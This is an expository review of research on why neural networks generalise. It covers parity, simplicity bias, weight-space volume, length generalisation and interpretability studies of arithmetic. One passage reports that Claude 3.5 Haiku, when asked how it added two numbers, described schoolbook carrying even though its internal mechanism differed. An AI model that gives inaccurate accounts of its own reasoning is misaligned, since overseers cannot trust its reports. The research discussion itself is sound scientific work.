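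None of this explains why small transformers fail on the parity of all eight bits. The subset is known, so the argument about many candidates doesn't apply. Overfitting can't be the reason either, because the networks couldn't fit their training data. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign of an optimisation barrier.

A better explanation starts from sensitivity, the quantity Kozachinskiy and colleagues counted, which is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity, it is always N. In a transformer that spreads its attention over N positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/N. Normalisation can magnify this change, but only if it divides by a number close to zero, which rarely happens when the weights are random.

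*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, June 2026) shows that if a transformer is wide enough for its depth and has random weights, then with probability 1 it has some inputs of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length. These are inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so a random transformer almost surely fails to compute it at large input lengths. A function chosen uniformly at random has an input of sensitivity zero only about 63% of the time, so the architecture itself is biased toward functions that have one.

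The theorem concerns random weights, and training changes the weights, so Kövér and colleagues go too far in calling functions without such inputs "provably unlearnable". The theorem also covers the function that copies the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer, yet transformers in their own experiments learned this function reliably at moderate lengths. The transformers also learned majority, while networks trained on parity never developed the right sensitivity. The theorem makes parity's difficulty less surprising, but it isn't enough to predict which functions a network will learn at the lengths people use.

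Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proposed another measure, the globality degree, in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024). It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs, give appreciable information about the answer. For the parity of a few hidden bits, it is essentially the number of those bits.

The paper illustrates this with a puzzle about graphs. The input lists the connections among 2n points, which form either one loop or two separate loops of n points each. The network has to determine whether two marked points are in the same loop. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. Training time for transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million weights grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model couldn't learn the puzzle for n = 7 or above within 100,000 steps.

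On ordinary random graphs with 24 points, a transformer reached over 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. But it had apparently learned a shortcut based on how many connections each point has, since points with many connections are more likely to be connected to each other. The loop puzzle removes that clue because every point has two connections.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task exactly when its globality stays constant as the input grows. Under some technical assumptions, they proved that training fails for a variant of the puzzle in which the points form either one loop or three. The general conjecture is still unproved.

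The conjecture's claim that low globality makes a function learnable also has a problem. The definition of globality treats the number of 1s in the input as known, and that number determines the parity of all the bits. Full parity therefore has a globality of zero, so the conjecture implies that it is learnable. The small transformers that failed to learn it can't refute a claim about what happens as networks and inputs grow, but they show that low globality isn't enough in practice.

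### Supplying the intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy to learn if the training examples include the intermediate steps. Suppose each 40-bit example comes with a running total, which gives the parity of the chosen bits among the first one, two, three and so on up to 40 positions. Each total depends only on the previous total and one input bit. If that bit is one of the chosen bits, the total is their XOR, and otherwise it is a copy of the previous total. The learner then has 40 small problems to solve instead of one with 10¹² candidate subsets.

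These steps contain far more information than the final label. If an example were all 1s, its running total would change exactly at the chosen positions and reveal the whole subset. Whoever writes the steps must already know the rule or be able to work it out.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the benefit of intermediate labels on an image task. Each example contained k small images of a line that sloped up or down, and the answer was the parity of the slopes. They trained one network on the final answer alone and another on the correct label for each image as well. The second network learned much faster, so they trained it for only 2,500 steps, versus 20,000 for the first. The gap widened quickly as k increased, until the network without intermediate labels made no progress.

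A transformer can write the steps in a chain of thought, also called a scratchpad. Abbe and colleagues extended their impossibility theorem to scratchpads whose contents receive no direct training. The extra space makes a network more expressive but gives gradient descent no signal about what to write there. When the training data include useful steps, learning depends on the globality of each step, which can be low even if the whole task is highly global.

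Learning the steps doesn't guarantee that a model can continue them on longer inputs. Abbe and colleagues got better results with an "inductive scratchpad", designed so that each step builds on the previous state. Models trained on parities of up to 30 bits then worked on 50 to 55 bits. On integer addition, models generalized from 10 digits to 18 in one format and from 4 to 26 in another. These are real improvements, but a person who understood the procedure could continue it to any length, given enough time and paper.

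Training on easier examples first, known as a curriculum, can also help. Suppose the hidden subset contains 20 of the 40 bits, and in the early examples each bit is 1 only 5% of the time. The other 19 chosen bits then contain an even number of 1s about 57% of the time. So the label is 1 about 57% of the time when a particular chosen bit is 1, and 43% of the time when it is 0. Bits outside the subset make no difference. A few thousand examples are enough to pick out the chosen bits, and training can then move on to ordinary inputs. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs have a favourable distribution.

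Text written by people includes many worked solutions, and easy problems alongside hard ones, so a language model gets much of this help without anyone designing a curriculum. This somewhat supports Sutskever's view that practical data rarely resemble the cases where gradient descent fails. But it also means that a model's success on a task may depend on people having already broken the task into learnable steps.

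A trained model may be able to go further by devising steps of its own. The theorem about unsupervised scratchpads doesn't rule this out, since it assumes random starting weights. Dmitry had suggested that a network which already knew some language and logic could solve parity indirectly. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is much stronger evidence that this is possible. Brunner and colleagues count it among a flood of AI-based breakthroughs in mathematics, and the solution can't have come from existing text, because no algorithm that fast was known. Even if gradient descent can't find many circuits directly, it may still produce a system that can find the corresponding algorithms by reasoning.

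## Which circuit training prefers when many fit the data

On most practical problems, a large network can fit its training examples with countless circuits, most of which would give useless answers on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels, which Furman used as evidence for program synthesis, shows how easily gradient descent reaches the useless ones. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the version they republished in 2021, reports that standard image networks learned every random label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. The networks were wrong on 90% of new photographs, the error rate expected from guessing. Another network learned 95.2% of 1.2 million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training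 on the real ones.

Even a small network can memorise its training labels. "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" describes a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights are enough. The networks trained in the paper do well on real labels even though they can also represent circuits that memorise, and training can reach those circuits.

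Engineers often add techniques meant to favour simpler solutions, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Their effect is modest. Removing both weight decay and the altered copies of photographs used as extra training data lowered one network's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 photographs only from about 89% to 86%. Most of the networks tested could still memorise random labels with weight decay on. So the preference for circuits that generalise must come mainly from the architecture, the starting weights or gradient descent itself.

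### Simple functions take up more of the weight space

Perhaps training finds simple functions because so many weight settings compute them. Take a threshold unit with two inputs and no b, which outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0. If we draw both weights independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero, the unit computes one of six functions:

| Weights | Function | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
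| Both negative | always 0 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | OR | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | copy x₁ | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | x₁ and not x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₂ larger in size | copy x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₁ larger in size | x₂ and not x₁ | 1/8 |

The shares become far more uneven with more inputs. With seven inputs there are 128 rows, and the unit always outputs 0 if all seven weights are negative, which happens once in 128 draws. Tossing a coin for each of the 128 outputs would produce that function about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, physicists at Oxford, cite a proof that for such a unit, every possible number of 1s among the outputs, from 0 to 127, is equally likely. Very few functions have almost all their outputs the same, so each of these gets a large share on average.

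They also review experiments that drew random weights for deeper networks and recorded which function each network computed. The probability of a function f roughly obeyed a ceiling of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b don't depend on f. K(f) is an estimate of how far one can compress the list of the function's outputs. If a is 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of 1,024. Other ways of measuring complexity, such as the number of operations in the shortest logical formula, gave similar rankings. The formula is only an upper limit, so some simple functions can still be rare.

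One reason for the pattern is that simple functions leave many weights free. If a spare unit has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight that is close enough to zero, the incoming weights can take almost any values without changing the network's output. These free weights are like the free bits at the end of a short program in Bushnaq's example. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that the functions a narrow network could compute take up a disproportionately large part of a wide network's weight space.

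The same architecture can lose its simplicity bias when the scale of its random weights changes. In deep networks whose units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, the bias weakens once the weights are large enough. Small differences between inputs then grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Mingard and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinite depth every function becomes equally likely, which leaves a learner with no basis for predicting anything it hasn't seen. Engineers rarely use such settings.

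The data have to be simple too. Estimates cited by Mingard and colleagues suggest that images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, vary in only about 15 independent ways, although each has 784 pixels. For CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers, the estimate is about 35.

### Does gradient descent follow the volume?

In 2023 Chiang and colleagues tested the volume argument without using gradient descent. They drew random weights until a network got all its training examples right. These networks were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. This is good evidence that gradient descent isn't necessary for generalisation on very small data sets. If each of 20 yes-or-no labels has an even chance of being right, a random network fits them all about once in a million draws. For 1,000 labels it would take about 10³⁰¹ draws. The simplicity bias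 improves these odds, but not enough to make guessing practical on large data sets.

Guessing weights at random doesn't reproduce everything gradient descent does, even on small problems. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that widening networks improved accuracy on new examples under gradient descent but not under random guessing. Deepening them reduced accuracy under both methods. At least in these experiments, the benefit of width came from gradient descent. This favours Cannell's idea that spare units help the search.

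Mingard and colleagues compared estimates of two probabilities on larger data. The first is the probability that gradient descent arrives at a given function. The second is the probability that random weights compute that function, counting only weights that fit the training data. The two were close for several kinds of network on images of digits, images of clothing and film reviews. The second estimate came from formulas for infinitely wide networks, since nobody could draw enough random weights to measure the probability directly. In the usual form of these formulas, training doesn't change a network's features, so the comparison may miss part of what real networks learn.

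Mingard and colleagues conclude that volume explains why large networks generalise at all, which they consider the main question. They use gradient descent to explain the smaller question of how to improve a network that already generalises. For example, using smaller batches can raise accuracy by up to five percentage points.

Kaarel and Dmitry object that a local search can miss functions that take up a lot of weight space, and the failures on parity suggest they are right. The comparisons on images don't refute this objection, because image tasks have many partial solutions that training can improve step by step.

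Bayesian networks offer a possible test, but the results have been mixed. A Bayesian network averages the predictions of all settings of the weights instead of choosing one, and counts each setting in proportion to its prior probability and how well it fits the data. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that such networks predicted worse than ordinary ones on images and film reviews, unless the researchers artificially concentrated the average on the best-fitting weights. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran much longer computations and found that Bayesian networks could outperform ordinary training. They traced most of the earlier problem to the use of altered copies of the training images. But their Bayesian networks did surprisingly badly when the test images differed from the training images, for instance through added noise.

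These studies are inconclusive because nobody can compute the full average for a large network. Researchers approximate it by taking a long random walk through the weights, but this is also a local search and may never visit the regions that hold most of the volume. The volume argument explains fairly well why random solutions to easy problems are often good, but it is poor at predicting which solutions gradient descent can reach on hard problems.

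### Small weights and small circuits

Gradient descent may also prefer small weights for reasons unrelated to volume. In a linear model, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, training from zero leads to the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit the data perfectly, even without weight decay. If deep networks behave similarly, we need to know which functions small weights can compute.

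Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, answers this question for residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to the numbers it receives. Roughly, Jacot multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the network's output responds to it, and adds up the results to get R. One can then delete all but about R²/ε² connections while changing the output by no more than about ε. With R = 100 and ε = 0.1, about a million connections are enough, however big the original network was. The actual theorem uses a more complicated version of R.

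Jacot also shows how to turn a circuit into a ResNet whose R is roughly proportional to the circuit's size. Together, the two results mean that minimising R finds a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size, ignoring constants and logarithms. If 1,000 gates are enough, the circuit it finds could have up to about a million. R also penalises abrupt changes, so a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold can have a high R even though a tiny circuit can compute it.

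Finding the smallest circuit that fits some data is normally very hard, and no known method does much better than trying them all. But Jacot finds that if halving the error requires more than four times as many gates, the average of several functions takes little more computation than the functions themselves. The set of functions that small circuits can compute is then approximately convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays roughly inside the set. On convex problems, local search doesn't get stuck in poor solutions. Jacot estimates that language models are far inside this range, but leaves a proof that gradient descent finds the minimum to future work. Ordinary weight decay minimises the sum of squared weights rather than R, so it's unclear whether practical training minimises R.

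*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* proves a closer match, but for a less common architecture. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly and has a memory that grows as it runs, so it can carry out any program. Suppose every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a function. As K grows, the smallest sum of squared weights that computes the function approaches

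δ²K / log₂ K.

The logarithm appears because the position of a non-zero weight in a large table encodes roughly log₂ K bits, so K bits need only about K/log₂ K non-zero weights. But the two sides of the formula converge slowly as K grows. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of size δ, while the construction in the proof needs about 375,000.

If training with suitable weight decay reached the global minimum, it would compress the data nearly as well as the best program could, but the paper doesn't analyse whether it does. In small experiments, weight decay can move a network from memorising answers to using a general rule, an effect called grokking, but this falls far short of finding the shortest program. The paper also found that the volume argument doesn't easily extend to looped transformers. If the weights are drawn independently and the network grows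 without limit, either almost no networks have small weights or almost none ever output anything.

### Counting volume in bits

Other theorems restate the volume argument in terms of Solomonoff induction. They draw on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning when many weight settings compute the same function. The theory measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as we demand a better fit.

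Take two models whose correct output is always 0, each with two weights a and b between −1 and 1. The first outputs ax₁ + bx₂, so both weights must be close to 0. If a² + b² must be below one millionth, about 8 in 10 million weight settings qualify. The second outputs abx, so one small weight can make up for a large one. If (ab)² must be below one millionth, about 8 in 1,000 settings qualify, or ten thousand times as many. As the allowed error ε falls, the share of settings that qualify shrinks in proportion to ε for the first model and roughly in proportion to √ε for the second. The exponents, 1 and ½, are the models' learning coefficients. When ε is small, a lower coefficient means that randomly chosen weights are more likely to qualify, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

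Bushnaq's talk had offered only a rough analogy between networks and programs. *From SLT to AIT* proves part of it. Take a Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on every setting in some region of volume V, and any particular setting w. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose log-probabilities are within ε bits of w's on every input. Over n examples,

learner's total loss ≤ w's total loss + nε + log₂(V / V(ε)).

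Suppose one setting in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is close enough to a good predictor, with ε = 0.001. Over 100,000 examples, the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than the good predictor, or about 0.011 bits per example.

The bound doesn't assume that the examples come from the same source, so it still holds if a learner sees animals outdoors first and indoors later. But it limits only the total extra loss, to 1,100 bits, and the learner could follow the good predictor closely on the outdoor pictures and then incur all of that loss on the first indoor ones. The bound also assumes that the learner receives the correct label after each prediction and keeps learning, which a network with fixed weights doesn't do.

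Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, find the learning coefficient inside Solomonoff's sum. They construct a program that draws random weights for a model, refines them to ever higher precision and generates data from them. The probabilities it gives to data are within a factor of about 5.2 of those of the exact Bayesian learner. Since it is one of the programs in Solomonoff's sum, Solomonoff induction must do nearly as well. For n independent examples from a single source, under the theory's usual conditions, its total loss is at most about

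nL + λ log₂ n,

where L is the average loss of the best weights, λ is the learning coefficient, and the remaining terms are smaller. With a million examples, each unit of λ costs about 20 bits.

So Solomonoff induction can imitate Bayesian learning on a network. The claim that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction with less compute requires the reverse, that Bayesian learning on a network does nearly as well as an average over all programs with similar limits on time and memory. Bushnaq expects this to be false for many architectures. A family of polynomials, for example, also has adjustable numbers but probably doesn't behave like a collection of programs. The claim might be true of transformers with chain of thought, but he tried to prove this and found it harder than expected. Even a proof would cover only Bayesian learners, so it wouldn't answer Kaarel and Dmitry's objection.

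### Simple in which language?

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026) makes the most ambitious claim about simplicity bias. It starts from the no-free-lunch theorem and asks where a learner's bias could come from. It argues that experience can't supply the bias. Simple rules have usually worked before, but expecting them to work on future problems is another prediction about unseen cases, so the theorem applies to it too. Evolution can't supply the bias either. If a population starts with equal numbers of creatures computing each possible function, those that survive the first three tests do no better than chance on the fourth.

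The paper solves this by running Solomonoff induction with access to everything the learner already knows, such as a copy of the internet. A program then counts as short if it is short when written using that information. The main theorem shows that a rival method can predict better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. To do better by 500 bits, it would need about 500 bits of such information, and no short program can generate that much on its own.

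Sterkenburg gives reasons to doubt that simplicity contributes to such results. The choice of programming language can matter even in the long run, since for any two versions of Solomonoff induction there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. One can also define the same family of learners without giving shorter programs more weight. They are reliable because they give some weight to every computable way of generating the data, and Sterkenburg can't see what a preference for simplicity adds.

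The September paper accepts much of this but drops the search for an absolute notion of simplicity. By its standard, the transformer is simple today but was complicated in 1960. This is a sensible way to define a good bias, but it supports the case for scaling less than the paper's title suggests. The theorem assumes unlimited computing power and doesn't establish how much information a practical learner needs at the start. The paper finds only "some indications" of a universal simplicity bias in trained networks.

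### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

A simplicity bias can also lead a network to a shortcut. Suppose it has to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds in its data are on water. The background is an easy clue, but it fails on a duck in a field. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a learner will move on to a better rule. They model it as choosing the rule with the lowest total cost in bits,

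L + N·D,

where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is how many extra bits per example the rule needs compared with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. The following figures are invented to show how this works:

| Rule | L | D | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the background | 1,000 | 0.20 | below 100,000 |
| Look at the bird | 11,000 | 0.10 | between 100,000 and 1 million |
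| Also work out which collection the photograph came from | 61,000 | 0.05 | above 1 million |

The first change supports Gwern's argument that superficial tricks fail when there are more data, and his comparison between a table of sums and an adding circuit relies on the same arithmetic. The second change can make predictions on new data worse. Different collections of photographs may contain different proportions of water birds, so a network can improve its predictions on the training data by recognising which collection a photograph came from. On photographs from a new collection, this rule can do worse than one that uses only the bird.

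Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits, where a network had to say whether the digit was above or below 5. Colour was an unreliable clue. A strip of pixels at the edge also identified the image's group, but only if the network memorised enough patterns. As the amount of data grew, the networks changed which clues they relied on in the order the theory predicted. But the length of a rule here depends on the learner, since a network may find some rules easier from the outset. The result therefore supports the claim that training prefers rules that are short for that network, which is compatible with Sterkenburg's view.

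### Copying a bit that never changed

Even a rule as simple as copying can be hard for a network to extend to new cases. If a network is trained to copy rows of bits, written as +1 and −1, and the last bit is always +1 in training while the others vary freely, it may fail when the last bit is −1. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a similar problem in 1998 with networks that learned to copy even binary numbers and then failed on odd ones.

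Give the last output its own linear unit, with weights starting at zero. The other input bits are unrelated to its target, so their weights stay at zero if the examples are balanced. That leaves wx + b, where x is the last input bit. Since x is always +1 in training, any w and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. These include copying (w = 1, b = 0) and always answering +1 (w = 0, b = 1). With half the squared error as the loss, its slope is w + b − 1 for both w and b, so they receive identical corrections and end at ½ each. When the last bit is −1 for the first time, the unit outputs

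½ × (−1) + ½ = 0,

which is exactly halfway between the two possible answers.

The values ½ and ½ have a sum of squares of ½, the smallest of any that fit, while either rule has a sum of 1. So the preference for small weights leads to neither of the rules a person would consider. A million more examples that end in +1 wouldn't change this. The way we write the bits matters too. If they are 0 and 1 and the last one is always 0 in training, training never corrects its weight, and the unit outputs 0 the first time that bit is 1.

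If every position instead uses the same w and b, only w = 1 and b = 0 fit the data, because the other positions contain both +1 and −1. The network therefore copies a −1 in the last position correctly the first time it appears. Sharing weights removes the "always +1" rule from the hypothesis class, which helps only if that rule is false. This is the simplest form of Skalse's point about rules with variables, and a small change in architecture supplies the missing variable.

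### From short inputs to long ones

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it already has much of this sharing. But it needs information about word order. One common method adds a learned vector to each token according to its position. If no training text has more than 32 tokens, the vector for position 33 never receives a useful correction, much like the weight for a bit that is always 0.

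Ruoss and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by giving short training inputs random position numbers, in increasing order, from a range large enough for the longer test inputs. The network could then train all its position vectors without seeing a long input. Across 15 tasks, accuracy on longer inputs rose by an average of 12%. Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) compared several standard ways of marking positions with leaving them unmarked, and leaving them unmarked did best overall on longer inputs. Even without marking, a language model has some information about order because each token can attend only to earlier ones.

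Making the model bigger doesn't seem to solve the problem. Anil and colleagues (2022) trained language models of different sizes on short problems, and the larger models also failed on longer ones. They did much better when the prompt contained a few worked examples and the models wrote out their steps.

The best-known successes involve adding numbers. In 2024 Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer on numbers of up to 40 digits, and it added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy. They wrote the digits in reverse order and labelled them so that the network could match up digits in the same place. Even so, the results varied widely with the random starting weights and the order of the examples. McLeish and colleagues (2024) trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and reached 99% accuracy at 100 digits by giving each digit a vector that encoded its place in the number. These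 networks learned rules that extend far beyond their training data, but with help from people who knew how addition works.

In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs is likely to succeed on longer ones if a short program, in a language suited to what transformers can do, solves the task at every length. In 2024 Huang and colleagues proved a related result for tasks that a version of C-RASP can solve. Their idealised learner chooses, among all transformers that fit the shorter inputs, the one with the lowest penalty on its weights and size. Once the training inputs are long enough, that transformer also works on longer ones. Like the theorems about small weights, the proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds this transformer. Still, C-RASP's record in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments makes it a useful but imperfect guide to which rules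 transformers extend to longer inputs.

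## What has been found inside trained networks

Furman expects trained networks to contain algorithms, while Skalse suspects that language models are huge collections of rules of thumb. Researchers can investigate this by reading every weight in a trained network, or by changing any number inside it while it runs and seeing how the output changes. Their most complete explanation is of a small network that does addition.

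### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where sums wrap round to 0 at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the sums it had never trained on climbed to nearly 100%, a clear case of the delayed generalization known as grokking.

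The weights show how the network does it. For each of five whole numbers k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the first layer of the finished network turns each input a into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, which give a point on a circle. With k = 14, and ignoring whole turns, the number 100 sits 0.389 of the way round the circle and 50 sits 0.195 of the way. These add up to 0.584, which is the position of 37, or 150 − 113. Because angles repeat after a full turn, the network needs no separate step to subtract 113.

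The network holds sines and cosines instead of the angles themselves, so its middle layers combine them using the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The last layer then scores every possible answer c by adding up

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the five values of k. For the right answer each cosine is 1, so if the five count equally, the total is 5. A single circle wouldn't be enough. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. On all five circles together it scores only 1.4.

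Researchers can easily see patterns in weights that the network doesn't rely on, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by ablation, which means deleting part of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while deleting everything except those five reduced the error by 70%. When they replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines, the error rose by only 3%.

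Running similar deletions on copies saved during training showed when the algorithm formed. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised, and the five frequencies did nothing. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 the trigonometric circuit formed steadily while the error on unseen sums stayed almost flat, as had happened with the short parities. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the error on unseen sums fell sharply. The networks never grokked without weight decay or some other penalty on complexity, and with enough training data they generalised without a delay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that training also speeds up when the architecture leaves less room for memorising.

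This is very good evidence that gradient descent can build an algorithm nobody programmed, and can do so after the network has already fit the training data by memorising it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric method in an image generator that learned the sums from pictures, so the method doesn't depend on receiving the numbers as symbols. But the algorithm is general only within narrow limits. Nanda and colleagues' network has one input for each of the 113 numbers, so it fills in the rest of a finite table and cannot accept a larger number.

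### The same task, a different algorithm

Networks very like this one often add in another way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the rotation method the Clock and this second method the Pizza. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. For points at angles x and y, the midpoint lies along the direction (x + y)/2, so it still carries information about the sum. Its distance from the centre is |cos((x − y)/2)|, which is close to zero when the points are nearly opposite. This makes a single circle unreliable for some pairs, and the networks often run several imperfect copies of the method in parallel. Small changes in a network's width or attention strength can switch it abruptly from one method to the other.

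Whether these are two algorithms depends on how abstractly one describes them. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups narrow it to one. The k = 14 circle above is an example, since it can barely distinguish answers that are 8 apart. Furman's difficulty in defining what it means for a network to have learned a program arises even on this simple task.

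### Detectors made of detectors

In 2020 Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network trained on the realistic task of sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Units in its first layers respond to edges and patches of texture, later ones to curves, and still later ones to parts such as eyes and wheels. The researchers also traced the weights between layers and found that a unit for dog heads gets its strongest inputs from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The car unit draws on units for windows, wheels and car bodies, with weights that favour windows above wheels. The same edge detectors feed the units for wheels, faces and buildings.

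Cannell's account of deep learning predicts this sharing of parts, which is more organised than a stack of separate templates. But checking for wheels under windows doesn't require variables or a procedure with many steps, so these circuits can't show whether networks learn the kind of rule Skalse has in mind.

### How language models do sums

Arithmetic is a better test, because we know what a general method looks like. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models, including Meta's Llama3-8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. About 200 units in each later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's units, were enough to produce the answers. Most of these units follow a narrow rule. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when, for example,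 the first number is even. Several rules together can give an answer that none of them gives alone. Of the numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of those three, only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important units into such types. When they switched off every unit of one type, accuracy on the problems it should affect fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published copies from throughout its training, the rules built up gradually from early on, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method or were being replaced by a later one. The researchers call the result a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorising and an algorithm. They acknowledge that people chose the categories, and that these models read a number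 such as 226 as one token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as children do.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59, and published the result in the company's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a stored fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and only 95 fits both results. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

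The stored fact was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One case was when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume number equals the year minus 1,959. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the pieces may be narrow, but the model reuses them in many different settings, much as a program calls a subroutine.

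Other studies of ordinary language models have found something closer to the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of Nikankin's models, uses a single adding mechanism for several tasks. When asked which month comes six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition takes place in 28 units, about 0.2% of one layer. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, explains that different groups of units compute the sum's remainder when divided by 2, 5, 10 and so on. For 14, those remainders are 0, 4 and 4.

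To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal numbers from one problem into another. When they copied the numbers from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the numbers from the August question into an unrelated sum, it answered 14, or sometimes 114, possibly because the months never require it to keep track of hundreds. Setting the remainders directly also changed the answers, but only when the researchers made the signal many times stronger than normal. Goodfire calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete".

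These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A unit that responds to sums with a certain remainder is a narrow heuristic on its own, but together with its neighbours it forms a step in an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such features but consider them only part of a messier mechanism. Nobody has shown that models perform carrying, the step that lets the school method work on numbers of any length. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers can detect information about carries inside models but haven't shown that the models use it, and it doubts that the circuits found so far actually perform the computation. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggests that a model tracks the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it, with some noise. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning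 in LLMs* (2026) treats the whole matter as open.

### Orbits without gravity

One can also test for general rules without opening the network, by seeing how it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation, even in systems it hadn't trained on. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, this should have been easy, since the force depends only on the masses and the distance r:

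F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

The model predicted the forces poorly. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best described its predictions, and got a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues turned this into a general test. They fine-tune a model on many small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, then check whether it gives the same answer to inputs that share a state. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A transformer trained on 20 million games gave matching answers for such pairs 70% of the time, no better than a transformer that hadn't trained on Othello, though several recurrent designs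 did improve with training. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the board, the results were often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. Training had rewarded legal moves, and the models had retained about as much information about the board as they needed to produce them.

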